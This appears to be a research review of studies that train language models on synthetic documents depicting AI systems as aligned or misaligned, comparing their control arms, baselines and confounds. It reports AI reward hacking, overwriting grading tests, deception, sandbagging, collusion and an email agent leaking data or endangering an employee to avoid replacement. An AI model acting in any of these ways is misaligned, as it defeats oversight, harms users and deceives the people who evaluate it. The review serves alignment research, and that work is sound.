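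A simpler possibility is that a model mentions reward more often after reading so much about it. Something like this happened in the S model, whose rate in the anti-hacking arm was high because the judge mistook recall of facts from the documents for reasoning about the request. The researchers regard the XL model's rise to 2.2% as genuine. Haiku's rate barely changed after training on the same corpus, so heavy exposure to the subject does not always have this effect.

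### How much remained after Anthropic's post-training

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models a minimal form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer format. The pro-hacking documents increased every harmful behavior the researchers tested, including deception and tailoring political answers to the user's stated views. The anti-hacking documents reduced the tailoring but had no effect on deception. In one test, the prompt included grading code with a visible flaw that let the model overwrite the tests. The pro-hacking model tried to overwrite them in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline and 0.01% for the anti-hacking model. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

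More realistic post-training removed nearly all of the deception and test overwriting. Smaller differences in hacking and political tailoring sometimes remained, more often after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers than after training on example conversations. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning works on replies the model produces, while example conversations come from outside the model. They ran the two methods separately and expect that a commercial pipeline using both would reduce the remaining differences further.

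A further experiment suggests that arms can differ in ways that low scores after post-training don't show. The researchers first trained all the models on helpful conversations, which reduced reward-seeking reasoning to low rates. They then trained the models in an environment that rewarded hacks as well as proper solutions. Hacking increased in every arm, but reward-seeking reasoning was much more common in models that had been trained on the pro-hacking documents.

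### One scenario with two endings

Tice and colleagues matched their corpora more closely. Their prompt gave the generator a scenario, the action the AI takes, the action it rejects, and a list of themes. Swapping the two actions was enough to turn a request for an aligned document into a request for a misaligned one. Both kinds of document had to explain why the AI took one action and rejected the other. Six language models wrote the documents, which average about 740 tokens. On average, each test question from the articles had 2,815 aligned and 2,780 misaligned documents.

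The published samples suggest that the corpora still differ in how they present the AI's behavior. The aligned documents mostly endorse what the AI does, whereas some of the misaligned ones treat its choice as a warning. For example, a textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities during a test states that it does not aim to endorse deception and promises to discuss safeguards. A model trained on such a text could learn that AIs deceive, that people disapprove when they do, or both. The samples are too few to establish how common this framing is, but if it is common, the misaligned corpus is not an exact opposite of the aligned one.

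An earlier version of the study had a more serious mismatch. The researchers added the aligned documents to training data from which they had removed text about AI, but added the misaligned documents to ordinary data, so the difference between the resulting models included the effect of removing that text. In the February 2026 version, they trained both the main aligned model and the main misaligned model on ordinary data plus that model's synthetic documents.

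### The continued-pretraining arms

The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included longer documents and 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which were there to teach the models the test format. In some arms, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data throughout training. Other arms received 500 million synthetic tokens only during midtraining.

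In the continued-pretraining arms, the finished baseline was trained on 1 billion more tokens, half synthetic and half replayed from midtraining. The table gives the share of misaligned choices made by the base models. The baseline, trained without synthetic documents, made misaligned choices 44.7% of the time on the questions from articles and 39.6% of the time on the held-out questions. The held-out questions came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents were based on them.

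| When the documents entered | Synthetic tokens | Aligned, articles | Aligned, held-out | Misaligned, articles | Misaligned, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 5.9% | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 4.3% | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% | 73.5% | 67.9% |

After continued pretraining, the aligned and misaligned arms are 72.6 points apart on the article questions. Both arms branched from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of tokens, with the same schedule and share of replay. Drift common to both arms cannot explain the gap. Each arm is a single run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence in either study that the message of a corpus can change a model's choices on a test.

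Whether aligned documents have far more influence than misaligned ones depends on when the model is trained on them, as well as on the choice of reference model. In continued pretraining, the misaligned documents raised the rate by 29 points and the aligned ones lowered it by 44. When the documents were included throughout training, the misaligned ones raised it by 6 points and the aligned ones lowered it by 36.

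The article questions are an easy test because the researchers wrote the synthetic documents from them. By proportion, 500 million tokens contain about 250 documents for every question. The two arms are still 67.3 points apart on the held-out questions, which are more informative, so the models did not merely memorize what the AI does in particular scenarios.

Even so, the held-out questions differ from the other set more in source than in kind. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, and every question, like the documents, gives an AI two options. The better option is usually obvious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model could do well by learning that the AI in a passage picks whichever option a safety researcher would approve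 of. That would meet the test's definition of a change in disposition, but it may not carry over to long tasks where nobody sets out the options.

Training on aligned documents throughout lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire, but hardly changed its scores on broad traits such as extraversion and openness. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on general personality.

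### No arm trained on replay alone

None of the eleven base models scored in the appendices continued training on 1 billion tokens of replay without synthetic documents, and the tables of post-trained models have no such arm either. The 72.6-point gap does not depend on a replay-only arm. Without one, however, it is unclear how much of each arm's distance from 44.7% is due to its own documents, since a replay-only model might have scored higher or lower than 44.7%.

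The change in learning rate gives reason to expect some drift. The rate had fallen to zero by the end of midtraining. For the extra stage, the researchers raised it back to its midtraining peak of 0.000225 over the first 1% of a run of about 240 steps, which is two or three steps. Gupta and colleagues showed that raising the rate again can worsen a model's predictions even on its own training data, although they did not measure dispositions.

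Midtraining provides more direct evidence. The model that read misaligned documents throughout became substantially less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its data stayed the same. Something other than a change in that share must have moved the score. Tice and colleagues did not expect the drop and found no obvious fault in their setup to explain it. However, midtraining introduced longer documents and multiple-choice questions, so the shift there may have been larger than any in a later stage that replayed the same mixture.

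However, another experiment makes large drift in the base models less likely, although it did not measure that drift. The researchers trained their post-trained models on 728 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, neither of which was meant to affect alignment. Misalignment rates generally stayed the same. This is the study's closest equivalent to a neutral arm, but it started from post-trained models, used conversations instead of documents, and had a peak learning rate about a third as high.

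The test format also limits the effect drift could have. A model too damaged to process the questions would score near 50%, so general damage could not produce a rate of 0.9% or 73.5%. However, the baseline's score of 44.7% was already close to 50%, and some of it may reflect position bias, which was stronger in the baseline than in any other model. Any further training that made the model's answers depend more on the content of the options could then have changed its score, whatever its dispositions were.

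A replay-only arm would have measured the effect of the extra steps and the higher learning rate. It would not have isolated the effect of the message, because both synthetic corpora also show the model hundreds of thousands of examples of AIs weighing high-stakes choices. For a control without that shared content, the researchers would have needed documents about similar scenarios in which the AI makes no choice.

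### Stories that did worse

Tice and colleagues also tried inserting two corpora of fiction during midtraining. One, of 881 million tokens, contained 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other, of 346 million tokens, contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. In the test, the researchers told the model that it was that character.

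Both did much worse than the scenario documents at reducing misaligned choices, so a good example of AI behavior is evidently not enough on its own for a model of this size. The researchers suggest that the scenario documents worked better partly because they resemble the test questions. Those documents are also almost entirely about what an AI does and why, whereas the stories include scenery, plots and other characters. In an online discussion of the work, the researchers guessed that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the character should behave. They also suggest that the models may have been too small to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

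The three corpora differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations is right. The rewritten books average about 169,000 tokens and the invented-character stories about 12,000, compared with 740 for the scenario documents. A model trained on the scenario documents therefore sees many more separate examples per million tokens. For a fairer comparison, the researchers propose generating documents about the invented character from the same scenarios as the main corpus. That would separate the effect of the new name from the effect of the fiction.

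One comparison in this experiment also uses the wrong baseline. The model trained on stories about the invented character made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered baseline, and Tice and colleagues count this as some evidence that the stories helped. But the fiction models were trained on data filtered to remove AI text, and filtering alone had reduced misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%. The filtered model is the right baseline for the stories, preferably tested with the same prompt.

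### After post-training

All the main models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on preferences between answers. This post-training did not include the capabilities-focused reinforcement learning that OpenAI used in its own test of this kind of document. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions. The later test used no system prompt.

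| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic documents | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The gap between the continued-pretraining arms shrank from 72.6 points to 30.5, and was 26.4 on the held-out questions. The remaining gap is larger than any that Hu and colleagues found after realistic post-training, but the two results are hard to compare because one test is a choice between two letters and the other is based on judgments of complete replies.

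The aligned models all got worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the post-training data, whose safety examples mostly cover toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. They also found that aligned documents give limited protection. When they fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

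After post-training, the model that had read misaligned documents throughout training was 8 points below the baseline, and 10 points below it on the held-out questions, so both messages had lowered the rate. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Documents about AI in high-stakes situations might also help regardless of how the AI behaves in them. The models trained from scratch with synthetic documents also saw their data in a different order from the baseline, so a difference unrelated to AI could have contributed. An arm with the same quantity of synthetic text about a topic other than AI would help separate these explanations.

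### Content or order?

The earlier version of the study reported that after further training on harmless material, the post-trained ordinary and misaligned models returned to the misalignment rates they had before post-training, while the aligned model stayed aligned or improved. A commenter asked whether this was due to the content of the aligned documents or to their early position in training. The commenter proposed fine-tuning the ordinary pretrained model on the same documents, then repeating the post-training and the further training. They guessed that content mattered more, and gave even odds that the documents' effect would persist about as well when they were introduced late.

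The researchers replied that they planned, in the following months, to study the timing and quantity of the documents. They also said developers may want to add the documents early so that they can reserve the last steps of training for improving capabilities, which later fine-tuning often degrades.

The continued-pretraining arms suggest that aligned documents do not need to be present from the beginning of training. After post-training, the model trained on them only at the end scored 15.2%, close to the 13.2% of the model trained on them throughout, even though it had seen less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. But the scores show no smooth trend with timing, since the midtraining-only model scored 24.2%, and with one run per arm, nobody knows how much of that is chance.

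In the newer version, which used a longer run of further training, the ordinary and misaligned models no longer returned to their earlier rates, so the aligned model's stability does not set it apart.

For misaligned documents, timing may matter more. The model trained on them throughout pretraining finished post-training at 26.9%, and the model trained on them at the end finished at 45.7%. However, the first model was trained on eleven times as many misaligned tokens. Training a model on only 500 million misaligned tokens, spread across all of pretraining, would show whether the difference came from timing or quantity.

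## Studies that use unrelated text, another specification or no extra training

In their shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues trained some models on text about AI dispatchers who follow the charter and others on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They trained control models for the same time on only general text from Dolmino. Hu and colleagues and Tice and colleagues did not include an equally long control run on text that carried neither of their two messages. Other groups have compared models trained on documents about one set of values with models trained on documents about another, or with models that skipped the document stage.

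### Charter, profit and unrelated text

The charter and profit corpora are unusually well matched. A planning model chose each document's title, audience and subject from a short description of ship dispatching that mentioned neither rule. One writing model then wrote the document twice, once for each rule. Each corpus has about 47.5 million tokens. A model trained on its corpus four times, for a total of 190 million tokens, along with an equal amount of Dolmino. The control models trained on about 380 million tokens of Dolmino with the same learning-rate schedule.

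All the models then received the same instruction training and 8,192 task examples. In the main version, these examples were ambiguous because the charter's crew was also the cheapest. The test used cases where the two rules lead to different crews. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, chose the charter's crew.

| Task examples | Charter documents | Dolmino only | Profit documents |
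|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favor profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favor the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favor the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

With ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised the rate by 53 points and the profit documents lowered it by 32. Comparing the two corpora only with each other would have shown just the 85-point gap.

In the bottom row, the charter model follows the charter 98% of the time, but the control model does equally well without training on any text about the charter. The task examples were enough to produce this result, so it can't be attributed to the charter text.

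The paper's best-known result is that a little conflicting data erases the effect of the documents. Comparison with the control supports this only for the charter documents, whose effect shrank from 53 points to 8 when 2% of the examples favored profit. When 2% of the examples favored the charter instead, the profit model's charter rate rose from 5% to 38%, but the control's rose from 37% to 77%, so the profit documents still lowered the rate by 39 points. The main text describes the preference as reversed in both directions, although the profit model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew (46% to 38%).

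According to an appendix, this was the only case of significant resistance. In Gemma 27B, the next largest model, the profit arm ended at 78% and the control at 85%. The 39-point figure is also approximate, because about a tenth of the answers from both GLM models in that row were unreadable.

### Rules that the task examples left out

Seven rules in the charter can decide which crew gets a run, but only five of them decided any of the task examples. The other two, a weekly limit on runs and a tie-break that favors crews with more deferrals, appeared in the charter documents. For this test, every example followed the charter, so a model could get them all right without knowing those two rules.

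Charter and control models both learned the five demonstrated rules. On the two rules missing from the demonstrations, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points in GLM (from 19% to 53%) and by 11 points in Gemma 27B (from 26% to 37%). This is decent evidence that training on text about a rule can affect choices that no example demonstrated. The effect is modest, since GLM still broke the two rules in nearly half of the cases.

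Subtracting the control matters just as much when researchers compare two versions of a corpus. Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples for every rule from the charter documents and retrained Gemma 12B, a smaller model, this time with ambiguous task examples. The charter rate was 65% with the full documents, 37% without the worked examples and 22% for the control. Removing the worked examples therefore reduced the documents' effect over the control from 43 points to 15, a drop of about two thirds, while the raw rate fell by a bit less than half.

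### How much the control itself varies

The researchers trained Gemma 27B on four different amounts of documents, each with a control that had the same total number of tokens. They measured the charter rates after ambiguous task examples.

| Document tokens | Charter documents | Dolmino only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| 19 million | 46% | 32% | 14 points |
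| 50 million | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| 190 million | 75% | 43% | 32 points |

The control rate ranges from 26% to 43%, without a steady trend, across models trained on the same kind of text. Each rate comes from 3,000 decisions, so the choice of test questions should account for only one or two percentage points of that variation. Each cell is a single training run, so chance differences between runs are the most likely explanation, though dose could have an irregular effect.

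This makes the effect of dose less clear than the charter rates alone suggest. Between the last two doses with controls, the charter rate rises from 62% to 75%, but the content effect falls from 36 points to 32. Adding documents may have stopped helping, or the 50-million-token control may have scored low by chance. Baines and colleagues repeated the task training several times for one small model, which measures the variation from that stage but not from midtraining. At the largest dose, 1 billion document tokens, they trained only a charter model, so its 89% rate has no control.

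The 11-point gain on the missing rules in Gemma 27B is smaller than the 17-point range of these controls. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model's choice depends more on chance when the examples are ambiguous than when they all follow the charter. Still, I would not rely much on the 11-point gain until somebody repeats the run.

### What unrelated text leaves in

Before the task training, comparison with the same control is misleading. Gemma 12B chose the charter's crew 38% of the time after 50 million tokens of charter documents and 7% of the time after Dolmino alone, an apparent effect of 31 points. But the profit documents, whose prompts never mentioned the charter, also raised the rate, to 24%. This is because training on documents about either kind of dispatcher made the models better at giving a usable answer. About 5% of answers were unreadable in each document arm, compared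 with 79% for the control model.

The charter documents added only 14 points compared with the profit arm. The rest of the gain reflects familiarity with the topic. The shared task training largely fixed the problem of unreadable answers, leaving only about 1% in any arm.

The Dolmino control may also leave a little of the general drift unaccounted for. The midtrained models had less consistent preferences and refused somewhat more harmless requests than a GLM model that skipped midtraining, though their general knowledge hardly differed. The charter and profit arms were also slightly worse at following detailed instructions.

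### An unequal graft and an invented language

For their reinforcement-learning test, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason in writing. They trained a Gemma base model on the documents, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to Google's released assistant version of the model, a method they call grafting. This is the experiment that used unequal amounts of training text, 190 million tokens for the charter and 50 million for the control.

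The main text reports a 34-point gap after supervised training, but the full results table gives 40% for the charter graft and 20% for the control. The control moved irregularly across doses in Gemma 27B, so the 8-point gap after reinforcement learning shows only that no large difference survived. The profit graft also had 50 million tokens, which makes it a fairer comparison with the control. After supervised training, it chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, 7 points less often than the control.

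Unequal training matters less in a second setting. The researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, with oddities such as a double semicolon at the end of each line, and trained models on documents about it. In one series, the largest model took 1,425 training steps on documents and Dolmino, while its control took 282. Before any training on coding examples, the document model followed four of the language's rules 75% of the time and the control 0.4%. No plausible number of extra steps on Dolmino would have taught the control an invented language, so nearly all of the gap must come from the documents. After training on 1,024 coding examples that left out those four rules, the rates were 50% and zero.

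### Two explanations for the same preferences

Li and colleagues use a second specification as the control. A specification is a document in which developers describe how they want a model to behave. Their two specifications endorse the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, but one explains them by a fondness for affordable things and the other by a fondness for American things. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

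The models learned different values from those conversations. The affordability model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This result comes from four training runs.

This design avoids a problem with opposing corpora because neither specification is written against the other's value, so each can serve as a topic-matched control for the other. If the American documents produce more pro-American answers than the affordability documents do, most of the difference should come from the American documents. The separation is imperfect because many people associate cheap, widely sold goods with American goods, and web text presumably contains the same association.

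Baines and colleagues reproduced the experiment with six models and added copies that skipped the documents, the cheese conversations or both. They wanted to know whether the documents change what a model learns from the conversations, which is an interaction:

interaction = (score with both - score with conversations only) - (score with documents only - score with neither)

If training on documents shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless of their content, that amount appears in both brackets and cancels. The formula therefore removes general drift without a neutral corpus, as long as the drift doesn't change how strongly a model responds to the conversations. It also removes any direct effect of the documents on the model's values.

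Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama it was 0.16 for the American specification and -0.04 for affordability. Three models gave more pro-American answers after the American documents without the cheese conversations than with them. These results suggest that the cheese result depends a lot on the model, but they don't clearly establish a failure to replicate, because each case is a single run and the original data and scoring code were only partly available.

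### From 68% to 5%

Li and colleagues also tested a scenario closer to practical use. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can leak company information or endanger an employee to prevent this. The specification explains why a model should accept being replaced. The table gives the share of misaligned actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
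| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The drops from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% measure the combined effect of the documents and the fine-tuning conversations. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the documents account for at most 43 points of the drop in the first model and 7 in the second, Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they got 45 points and 3. The conversations therefore account for nearly all of the drop in Qwen3.

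Even these smaller differences include general drift, because the fine-tuning-only models skipped the document stage, which was 41 million tokens long in the scaling experiments. Li and colleagues' published summary describes models trained on the documents alone and models given only fine-tuning, but no model trained on neutral text before fine-tuning. Drift could affect the results because the test requires a long series of actions with tools, and a model that had become worse at using tools might do less harm only because it got less done.

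A further comparison makes drift unlikely to explain the whole effect. The researchers used equal amounts of data to train models on three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules. Qwen2.5 twisted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Since the amount of training was equal, these differences must come from the content or from chance, although the content of the fine-tuning data may have varied along with the documents.

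Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning replies with ones that violated the specification. In Qwen2.5, the misalignment rate of the document-trained model rose from 6% to 31%, which they take as a sign of fragility. But the rate for the model trained without the documents also rose, from 44% to 65%, so the reduction associated with the documents shrank only slightly, from 38 points to 34.

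### Animal welfare and city density

Brazilek and Tidmarsh used one of the closer controls among the smaller studies. They compared a model trained on documents about animal welfare with one trained on documents about urban density, a subject they chose because it is politically similar. They made the control documents with a matched pipeline. On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the urban-density model scored 44.8%. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion toward people, whom its training documents never mentioned.

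Using the same pipeline was important because the choice of generator also affected the score. With identical templates, documents from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. The gap of 8 or 9 points between Gemini and the other two is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between animals and cities. A control from another generator could therefore have hidden most of the effect or nearly doubled it. These were single runs, so some of the difference between generators may be chance.

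The study's most prominent numbers come from a much looser comparison. A model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 77%, and one trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. But the training data differed in quantity as well as format. The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens, 27 times as many as the second model's 0.19 million, because the second learned only from the assistant's short replies. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this, and they also call for a comparison with documents on random subjects.

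### Baselines that skip the documents

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trains a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that link misbehavior to a newly invented token. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give risky advice while its system prompt contains the token. The aim is for the model to behave well when the token is absent. An odd system prompt might achieve this by itself, so one baseline skips the documents but gets the same fine-tuning with the same prompts. The baseline's tokenizer splits the invented word into ordinary tokens.

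The prompts alone did not reduce misalignment. After training on documents about several kinds of unsafe behavior, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the baseline without midtraining. Its average misalignment rate on broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. Documents about rogue AIs or malicious users also helped, though they were not about risky advice. But the models trained on documents also had a new token in their vocabulary and 600 million more tokens of training than the baseline, half of them replay. The study also varies which behavior the documents associate with the new token, which tests the effect of the documents' meaning more closely than a comparison with any baseline without midtraining. The benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

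Jose and Stastny ask whether documents that present reward hacking as acceptable can stop a model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it later learns to hack. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing the tests. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning without the documents. They also trained models, with and without the documents, in a version of the environment with the loopholes patched.

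The comparison with the patched environment supports the main negative finding. Both models had been trained on the documents, but the one that learned to hack became more misaligned than the one in the patched environment, which could not hack. The documents therefore did not stop hacking from increasing misalignment.

The claim that the documents increased misalignment has less support. Hacking models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, and hacking models not trained on them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the probability that all four document runs would score above the other five is 1 in 126, which matches the reported p-value of 0.008. But these runs are repeats of the reinforcement learning. If all four document runs started from the same document-trained model, as the description suggests, they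 do not capture chance variation in the document training.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the documents' message from the effect of the extra training. The models trained on the documents also began hacking sooner, so they probably spent more of their 24 steps being rewarded for it. Adding a model trained on unrelated documents would address the first problem, and comparing the models after equal numbers of successful hacks would address the second.

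The full-length runs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* differ only in the contents of their text windows, so they have no such mismatch in the amount of training. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study and comparison | Intervention tokens | Control | What the arms share | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues, dispatchers | Up to 190 million with a control | Dolmino only | Total tokens, schedule, later training | Topic, synthetic style, twice as much Dolmino in the control |
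| Baines and colleagues, charter graft | 190 million | Dolmino graft at a dose of 50 million | Starting model, later training | Dose, topic, synthetic style |
| Li and colleagues, cheese | Not given in their summary | Another specification | Cheese preferences, fine-tuning data | Overlap between the two values |
| Li and colleagues, email agent | 41 million in the scaling experiments | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning data | The whole document stage |
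| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, city density | A few thousand documents | Synthetic documents on urban density | Generation pipeline, document format | Other differences between the subjects |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, questions and answers | 5.12 million | 0.19 million tokens of replies | Starting model, pro-animal message | Quantity, format, exact content |
| *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* | 300 million, plus 300 million of replay | No midtraining, same system prompts | Fine-tuning data and prompt wording | The whole document stage, the new token |
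| Jose and Stastny | About 200 million | Same reinforcement learning without documents | Problems and rewards | The whole document stage, earlier hacking |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Part of each 500-billion-token run | Full runs with other text in the windows | Number, length and order of windows | Any unmatched feature of the text |

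## Effects credited to content that had another cause

The cases in this section fall into three groups. In an overturned case, a later and fairer comparison contradicted a published claim. In a prevented case, the researchers' own control ruled out a conclusion that a before-and-after comparison would have suggested. In an untested case, the claim may well be true, but nobody has trained the comparison model that would settle it. Overturned claims are the rarest, and none of the disposition studies described so far contains one.

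### Good and bad AI stories, both followed by higher scores

Among the disposition studies, OpenAI's experiment with good and bad AI stories is the clearest example of a design that prevents effects from being credited to the wrong cause. The story stage used no replay, and the later reasoning training included no safety training, so neither replay nor safety training could hide or strengthen the stories' effect.

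The chat tests covered seven kinds of behavior:

- following the company's published rules for its models
- deceiving users in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic
- handling hard trade-offs that affect people's well-being
- giving harmful or power-seeking answers
- blackmailing someone to avoid replacement
- removing safety checks to improve performance
- answering questions about the model's own goals

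The good-story and bad-story models scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The good-story model did better on blackmail, and the bad-story model did better on trade-offs. These were also the two tests on which both models clearly beat the baseline model, which was not trained on the stories.

The model trained on bad stories improved more on trade-offs than the model trained on good stories, so good examples can't explain the gain there. On blackmail, some of the gain also appeared after training on bad stories. The rest may come from the good stories' message, but each condition was run only once.

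OpenAI's suggestion that the documents made AI alignment more salient is untested. To see why, let g be the effect of training on any extra 340 million tokens, and s the effect of reading about AI alignment however the AIs behave. Let m be the additional effect of the good stories' message, and n that of the bad stories' message. If these effects simply add up,

good-story score = baseline + g + s + m

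bad-story score = baseline + g + s + n

Both lines contain g + s, so the three scores cannot be used to separate g from s. Suppose the baseline scores 60, both trained models score 70, and neither message has an effect. Then g + s is 10, which could be all salience, all general training or any mixture of the two. A fourth model, trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated synthetic documents, would score about 60 + g. A score of 61 would suggest that most of the gain comes from the topic, while a score of 69 would mean that almost any extra documents produce most of it.

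General training could plausibly raise these scores. For example, every document in both corpora explains why an AI took one action and rejected another. A model that learned to explain its choices might score higher on a rubric about trade-offs without giving any more weight to AI alignment. Documents on unrelated topics could include the same kind of explanation, such as why an engineer chose one way to repair a bridge over another.

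A fourth model would not distinguish between two versions of the topic explanation. OpenAI suggests that salience may help a model learn good behavior from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. It also notes that such documents might make models better at recognizing tests, which would improve their scores without improving their behavior elsewhere. Because both effects come from the topic, researchers would need another measurement to separate them, such as how often references to being tested appear in each model's private reasoning. The same problem arises in Hu and colleagues' results, where reward-seeking reasoning rose in the largest model after training on each of their two corpora.

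On the multiple-choice tests, however, the good-story model scored highest, the baseline second and the bad-story model lowest, which supports the content claim for these questions. The gap between the two trained models was smaller than Tice and colleagues found, and all three models chose the aligned option more often than theirs did.

The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on the agentic tests, in which models carry out tasks with tools, so there was no overall gain to explain. These tests measure whether a model secretly breaks rules, deliberately underperforms or cheats on coding problems that it cannot solve honestly. The good-story model came first on tests of falsified logs and collusion between agents, but last on a test of checking long documents. If three models are equally aligned, each has a one-in-three chance of coming first on any test, so a few first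 places are weak evidence of better alignment.

### Irrelevant text on eight tasks

Gururangan and colleagues used irrelevant text as a control in their RoBERTa experiments well before these disposition experiments. The table shows how many points each kind of further training added to the original model's score on each of their eight tasks.

| Task | Irrelevant text | Change after irrelevant text | Change after relevant text | Difference |
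|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | Product reviews | -2.5 | +2.3 | 4.8 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | Product reviews | -0.3 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| Reasons for citing a paper | News | +3.4 | +12.4 | 9.0 |
| Relations in computer-science abstracts | News | +1.9 | +3.5 | 1.6 |
| Extremely partisan news | Computer-science papers | -10.2 | +1.6 | 11.8 |
| Topics of news articles | Computer-science papers | -0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
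| Helpfulness of product reviews | Biomedical papers | 0.0 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Biomedical papers | -0.9 | +0.4 | 1.3 |

Training on irrelevant text improved on the original model only on the two computer-science tasks. On one of these, which covers relations in computer-science abstracts, training on news produced more than half of the 3.5-point gain that followed training on computer-science papers. Without this control, the whole gain could have been credited to the papers' subject. The broader claim that relevance matters held up, since relevant text did better than irrelevant text on all eight tasks.

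The drop of 10.2 points on the partisan-news test is a rough estimate, because the test has only 65 articles and scores on it varied by about 5 points between runs after either kind of further training.

The choice of irrelevant text also matters. Gururangan and colleagues tested the news-trained model on the two review tasks. With news instead of biomedical papers as the control, the benefit of relevant text falls from 1.4 points to 1.0 for helpfulness and from 1.3 to 0.4 for film sentiment. News and product reviews share 40% of their most common words, and the researchers found news articles about the same films and phones as some of the reviews. News is therefore a closer control than biomedical papers, but it carries a greater risk of over-matching.

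### Medical models under a fairer comparison

The overturned claims came from several groups that had trained general models such as Llama further on journal articles and other medical text, and reported better results on medical questions. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Mani and colleagues compared ten medical language models, and two more that also interpret images, with the general models they came from. Of the nine earlier studies or releases that introduced these medical models, three had not made that comparison and none had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

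The researchers chose the question wording separately for each model. When prompts included worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of question format and examples on validation questions, then used the best one for the final test. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each difference, and counted a medical model as better only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero.

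They then repeated the analysis in a way that favored the medical models. They gave both models in each pair the prompt that suited the medical one, and counted the higher raw score as a win, however small the difference. The table shows how often the medical models won when the prompts had no worked examples.

| Questions | Separate prompts and significance tests | Medical model's prompt and raw scores |
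|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Medical images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

The choice of prompt changed whether Clinical Camel, a medical version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, appeared better or worse than Llama 2 on medical knowledge. Each prompt included three worked examples, and only statistically significant differences counted as wins or losses. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel, it won 54.5% of the comparisons and lost none. When each model used the prompt chosen for it, Clinical Camel won none and lost 36.4%. In one of these comparisons, apart from the worked examples, the two prompts differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

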